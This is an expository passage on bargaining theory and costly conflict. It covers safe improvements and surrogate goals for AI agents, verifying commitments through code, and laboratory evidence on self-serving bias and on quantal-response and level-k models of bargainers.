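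Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose instead that Anna and Bruno sell the savings to an outsider in advance. The two agree never to fight and to keep only what each would have had under the old rules. They sell a certificate that entitles its holder to the rest, which is 40 units if both demand 60 and 20 if both demand 40. A buyer who expects them to randomise as before values the certificate at 4/9 × 40 + 1/9 × 20 = 20 units. If the buyer pays that price, Anna and Bruno get 10 each, whatever they go on to demand. Their incentives stay the same, and each now averages 50. The scheme works only if the buyer can't influence their demands and if they don't learn the price beforehand, since they might infer from it what to expect from each other.

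Another version deals with threats. Suppose Bruno threatens to burn Anna's granary unless she pays him. She could commit to treating a threat to burn a straw model of the granary the same way as a threat to burn the granary itself. If the model is slightly easier for him to burn, he will threaten that instead, and if he carries out the threat, she loses only some straw. When an AI is designed to care about something like the straw model, AI researchers call that thing a surrogate goal.

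### Would the parties agree to it?

Nobody may want to join an arrangement even if it would make everyone better off once all had joined. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem with programs that renegotiate. Such a program starts with its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. If the proposals don't match, the players get what they would have got without renegotiating. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players always weakly prefer some program of this kind, provided they are certain that nobody will treat them worse for using it.

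But the players still have to propose the same improvement. After a clash, Anna may propose 60–40 and Bruno 40–60, which brings back the original problem. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various methods on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but generally made it harder to bargain over which one to use.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, each program proposes a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. Under further assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to include outcomes that guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the demand game that payoff is 40 for each player, so in a clash they would lose a total of 20 units instead of 40.

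The guarantee depends heavily on which outcomes are possible. If Anna and Bruno could demand any amount, each would get nothing under some efficient division, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero, which is less than either expects from a fight. The guarantee would then help only in disputes where fighting is worse than total surrender.

In a research agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists three reasons why a party might still refuse the arrangement. The other parties might bargain harder because they expect the arrangement to protect them from the consequences, they might stay out of it and bargain harder against those who join, or the parties might insist on incompatible improvements.

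Even the guarantee of 40 could encourage harder bargaining. If a fight is worth 30 to Anna, she risks 10 units by asking for 60 instead of 40, but she risks nothing if a clash guarantees her 40. The agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing this kind of problem in the 2024 proposal, which makes its fallback offer even to a program that has become more aggressive. Anna could instead offer the fallback only if Bruno asks for no more than he would have asked for without it. The agenda says this fix appears straightforward, though its details still need checking.

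The meaning of "without it" is also unclear. Suppose that Anna demands 60 whether or not Bruno joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50 if she had known from the start that he wouldn't. The prospect of the arrangement has already raised her demand, and Bruno can't lower it by refusing to join. Researchers disagree about whether that increase should make him refuse. They have also mostly assumed that the parties commit at the same time, and the results may change if one can move first.

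### What the parties can check

All these arrangements rely on checking what the other side has promised, and sometimes what it would have done in different circumstances. If Bruno shows Anna a program, he must also convince her that it controls what he does. The code might also contain the secret he is trying to protect.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computer. The copies would read each other's code and report only what each agent had committed to do and to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would delete its own contents. The agents would not need a mediator, but both sides would have to trust the computer.

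The code may be hard to read in any case. In a neural network, a commitment may be spread across a huge number of numerical settings, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other agents' code approximately. An approximate reading might be enough to recognise a peaceful program, but a small mistake could make a dangerous one look safe. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach that uses commitments others can verify afterwards.

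Finding a safe improvement can also be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's versions with payments are much easier to compute.

Some secrets may be too complicated to prove. Clifton imagines two vast civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many things that the only way to discover it is to run resource-intensive simulations. AI systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other well enough to prevent them. An AI that stopped to build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals.

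## Do real bargainers meet the assumptions?

The fights between Anna and Bruno follow from assumptions about how they think. Researchers can check some of those assumptions by putting real people in similar disputes and paying them according to the outcome.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek ran experiments on Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and the inability to commit. Conflict became much more common when power was about to shift and the players couldn't commit to a later division. Once power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

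The theory can account for this. In the two-period example, Anna attacks because she expects 140 units from fighting and the most that Bruno can credibly leave her is 130. If she didn't know whether he would lose 20 units or 5 by fighting tomorrow, she would still attack, because he would leave her even less if his loss were only 5. When a shift in power is large enough to cause a fight by itself, private information makes little difference to whether the two sides fight.

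In such games, the experimenter usually tells all the players the same odds and payoffs. This gives them something close to common knowledge of the game and a common prior, so these games can't show whether rivals outside experiments would have either.

### One case file, two predictions

A lawsuit gives people more to disagree about. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of people to settle a claim by a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew this. A judge had also read the testimony and decided on an award of $30,560, but the participants didn't know the amount.

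Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure:

1. Each person guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and named the settlement that a neutral outsider would consider fair.
2. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes they both submitted a figure, and if the figures overlapped, they settled at the midpoint.
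3. If the figures didn't overlap, each side owed $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. A pair that never settled got the judge's award, and each side owed $25,000 in fees.

These were play dollars, and every $10,000 was worth one real dollar. In units of $1,000, the case is close to Anna and Bruno's dispute, with 100 units at stake and each side losing 25 if they fail to agree. If both sides expect the same award, their bargaining range starts out 50 units wide. Each failed round narrows it by 10 units, because settling can no longer save them the fees they already owe.

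Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and the rest only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before the negotiation. Those who knew their roles from the start reached fewer settlements. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change an unslanted estimate afterwards.

The timing matters because earlier experiments had shown only that people who seemed more biased were less likely to settle, perhaps because combative people both expect more from a judge and concede less to an opponent. The researchers could change the bias without choosing different people by changing when people learned their roles. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias causes failures to agree and comes from evaluating information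 selectively.

### Listing your own weaknesses

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same case to test a remedy. The participants were 98 MBA students in Chicago and Pennsylvania, who earned points toward their grade in a negotiation class. All of them knew their roles before they read the file. About half then read a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and listed the weaknesses in their own.

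| | No list | Listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's guess of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the list, and one failed with it. Across both groups, a pair's two guesses differed by an average of $41,800 in the pairs that failed and $6,562 in the pairs that settled.

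Given the fees, a gap of $41,800 leaves a settlement range only about 8 units wide at the start, and one failed round eliminates it. After that, the pair has no settlement that both sides prefer to going before the judge. A gap of $21,783, the average without the list, leaves about 28 units at first and rules out a deal only after three failed rounds, so many of these pairs could still settle if they were quick.

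### Which assumption fails

These bargainers did not meet the assumption that people correctly process the information they share. Private information can't explain the gap, because both sides had the same file and knew it. Different priors are not a natural explanation either, because roles were assigned at random, so people who generally expect large awards were as likely to be defendants as plaintiffs.

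Under Fey and Ramsay's equivalence result, an analyst could still describe a plaintiff and a defendant as having different priors, but would have to explain why those priors depend on when people learn their roles.

Real bargainers also fall short of intelligence in Myerson's sense. In an earlier experiment, Babcock and colleagues told disputants about the bias, but this changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Anna and Bruno likewise learned nothing from each other's confidence when they had different priors.

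People can also be biased about what is fair. In 1979, David Messick and Keith Sentis told participants that someone had earned $25 for seven hours of work and asked what a person who had worked ten hours should get. Participants who had supposedly worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, nearly the same hourly rate, while those who had supposedly worked the seven hours said $30.29. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that, in a bargaining experiment with costly strikes, how biased the two sides were about fairness strongly predicted how long they would strike.

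People can be biased about what is fair without misjudging the odds. If Anna resents an unfair settlement enough, she may prefer to fight even though the settlement would give her more, and this is rational given her preferences. But if both sides' ideas of fairness shift in their own favour, the bargaining range can shrink just as it does when both are too optimistic.

### How reliable are these results?

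The evidence on the timing of roles has weakened. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original study, people who knew their roles before reading the file settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A statistical comparison that took the new data into account favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role, as the biased-reading explanation predicts.

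One problem with the list experiment is that, among the pairs who listed their weaknesses, the gap between their guesses no longer predicted how long they took to settle. Babcock and colleagues think the exercise both reduced the gap and made the remaining gap matter less. It may also have made people more willing to give way, whatever they expected from the judge. Because the note said awards often disappoint both sides, some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

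Real disputes involve larger stakes and more experienced people, but experience may not help much. Stark and Milyavsky studied 468 students from twelve American law schools, and they report that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments among practising lawyers too. Babcock and colleagues doubt that going to trial teaches people about their own bias, because a disputant would have to lose many times before blaming her own judgment instead of the judges'.

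Researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable for setting pay. The two sides' answers differed in self-serving ways, and the bias was related to failures to agree. Autor points out that the answers may have been strategic and that something else could have caused both the differences and the strikes.

### Imitating stubborn opponents

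In Abreu and Gul's model, if some bargainers are obstinate, rational ones will imitate them. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this prediction in laboratory experiments that included players whose demands never changed. Participants did imitate these players, though some instead opened with a demand low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent.

But participants made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and their disputes lasted longer. The aggressive demands might partly explain the longer disputes. In the earlier example, Anna and Bruno each demand 60 and give in at a rate of 0.2 a year, so they wait about two and a half years on average. If each demanded 70, whoever gave in would get only 30 units instead of 40, and the rate would fall to 0.075 under the formula. They would then wait between six and seven years on average. So people who asked for too much at the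 start would waste far more, even if they understood the rest of the game perfectly.

### Players who make mistakes

These experiments show where people depart from the standard model, but theorists still need an alternative. One common alternative in behavioural game theory allows for mistakes, and another limits how far players think ahead. *Overview of Behavioral Game Theory* (Crawford, 2015) describes the field as a combination of theory and mostly experimental evidence.

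In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × U), where U is the action's expected utility and λ measures how strongly the player responds to differences in utility. If λ is zero, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player chooses the best action almost every time. The model is still an equilibrium because players correctly anticipate how often the others will choose each action.

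Take the game in which Anna and Bruno each demand 60 or 40. If λ is 0.3, a demand worth 10 units more is about 20 times as likely. Suppose each player demands 60 with probability p. Demanding 60 is then worth 60 − 30p and demanding 40 is worth 40, so p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (20 − 30p))).

The solution is about 0.61, and they fight 38 per cent of the time. Fully rational players fight 44 per cent of the time in the equilibrium where they randomise. Players who choose their demands by tossing a coin fight only 25 per cent of the time and average 42.5 units each, compared with 40 for the rational players.

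Mistakes are more harmful when Anna and Bruno have settled into a convention that gives her the larger share. With the same λ, there is an equilibrium in which she almost always demands 60 and he does so 5 per cent of the time, so they fight in about one dispute in twenty. Fully rational players following this convention would never fight. Bruno loses 10 units when he demands 60, because he gets 30 from the fight instead of 40. If the fight were worth only 10 to him, he would lose 30 units and make the mistake about once in 8,000 disputes. So the model predicts that such players fight less often when fights are more destructive.

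Curtis Signorino applied quantal response to war in 1999. A model with complete information often predicts a single outcome with certainty, so one unexpected war contradicts it. Quantal response gives every outcome some probability, so researchers can estimate the model from historical data. Signorino showed that standard statistical methods can mislead because they ignore how states anticipate each other's choices. For instance, a stronger Anna has more reason to fight, but Bruno has more reason to give way, so her strength may have no simple relationship with the likelihood of war.

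The same formula can describe players who make no mistakes but have small private reasons for their choices that the analyst can't see, as in Harsanyi's account of why players seem to randomise. On this interpretation, quantal response equilibrium still assumes that players are rational, and drops only the assumption that the analyst's model has every payoff exactly right.

### Players who reason a few steps

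Level-k models keep the assumption that players choose a best reply to what they expect others to do, but drop the assumption that those expectations are correct. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each player picked a number from 0 to 100 and tried to get closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone's rationality is common knowledge, they should all pick 0. Many players chose numbers near 33, which is two thirds of 50, or near 22, which is two thirds of 33. These players may still have been rational. Someone who expects an average of 33 makes a best reply by picking 22, and she would probably lose by picking 0. The results are therefore stronger evidence against common knowledge of rationality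 than against rationality itself.

In the demand game, suppose that level-0 players choose either demand with equal probability:

- A level-1 player expects 45 from demanding 60 and 40 from demanding 40, so she demands 60.
- A level-2 player expects a demand of 60, so she asks for 40.
- A level-3 player expects a demand of 40, so she asks for 60.

The demands keep alternating at higher levels. Two level-1 players always fight, two level-2 players leave 20 units unclaimed, and a level-1 player and a level-2 player divide the 100 units without waste. If 60 per cent of people are at odd levels and pairs form at random, 36 per cent of pairs fight. Thinking one step further doesn't reliably prevent fights, because it turns a level-2 player, who never fights, into a level-3 player, who sometimes does.

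The prediction depends heavily on the rule for level 0. If level-0 players always demanded 60, level-1 players would demand 40, level-2 players would demand 60, and the demands at all higher levels would also be reversed.

Limited reasoning can also help people cooperate. In the email game, suppose a level-0 player disarms whenever she knows the neighbour has gone. Each extra step of reasoning makes one of the players wait for one more message before disarming. After seventeen messages, Anna would have to reason through more than thirty steps to find a reason to stay armed. People who stop after two or three steps would disarm and gain 10 units each. Lederman reached a similar conclusion by dropping the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, but his players can reason through any number of steps.

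### Myerson's defence

Experiments have contradicted the axioms, but Myerson still defends starting from rationality and intelligence. He describes research as a dialogue in which an analyst builds a simple model, a critic points out something it omits, and the analyst builds another model to see how much the omission matters. When the economist Gordon Tullock objected that the players in an example were probably risk-averse, Myerson treated this as a request for a second model. He also accepts models with inconsistent or ignorant players, once researchers have evidence of a specific kind.

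The experiments with the case file suit this method. The rational model provides the benchmark, because a person's guess about the award shouldn't depend on which side she was randomly assigned. Researchers can then measure the bias, predict its direction, and predict that disputes will become easier to settle when people consider the weaknesses in their own case. Tests could have shown this explanation to be wrong, unlike the loose appeals to irrationality that worried Myerson.

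Quantal response and level-k models make specific predictions only if the analyst restricts them before looking at the results, by limiting the kinds of mistakes players make in the first or fixing the level-0 rule in the second. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that without such limits, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game.

Myerson calls rationality a good first approximation for studying how people respond when the consequences of their actions change. The experiments by Quek and by Embrey and colleagues partly support this claim. People fought more when power was shifting, and they imitated obstinate opponents, as the theory predicts. But a model can correctly predict the direction of a change and still underestimate how much people waste, as it did for the participants who demanded too much.

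The assumption of intelligence is harder to defend. In the case-file experiments, the researchers knew about a bias that the disputants didn't know they had. Intelligent players who learned of the bias would have corrected their own estimates, but the disputants applied what they had learned only to their opponents.
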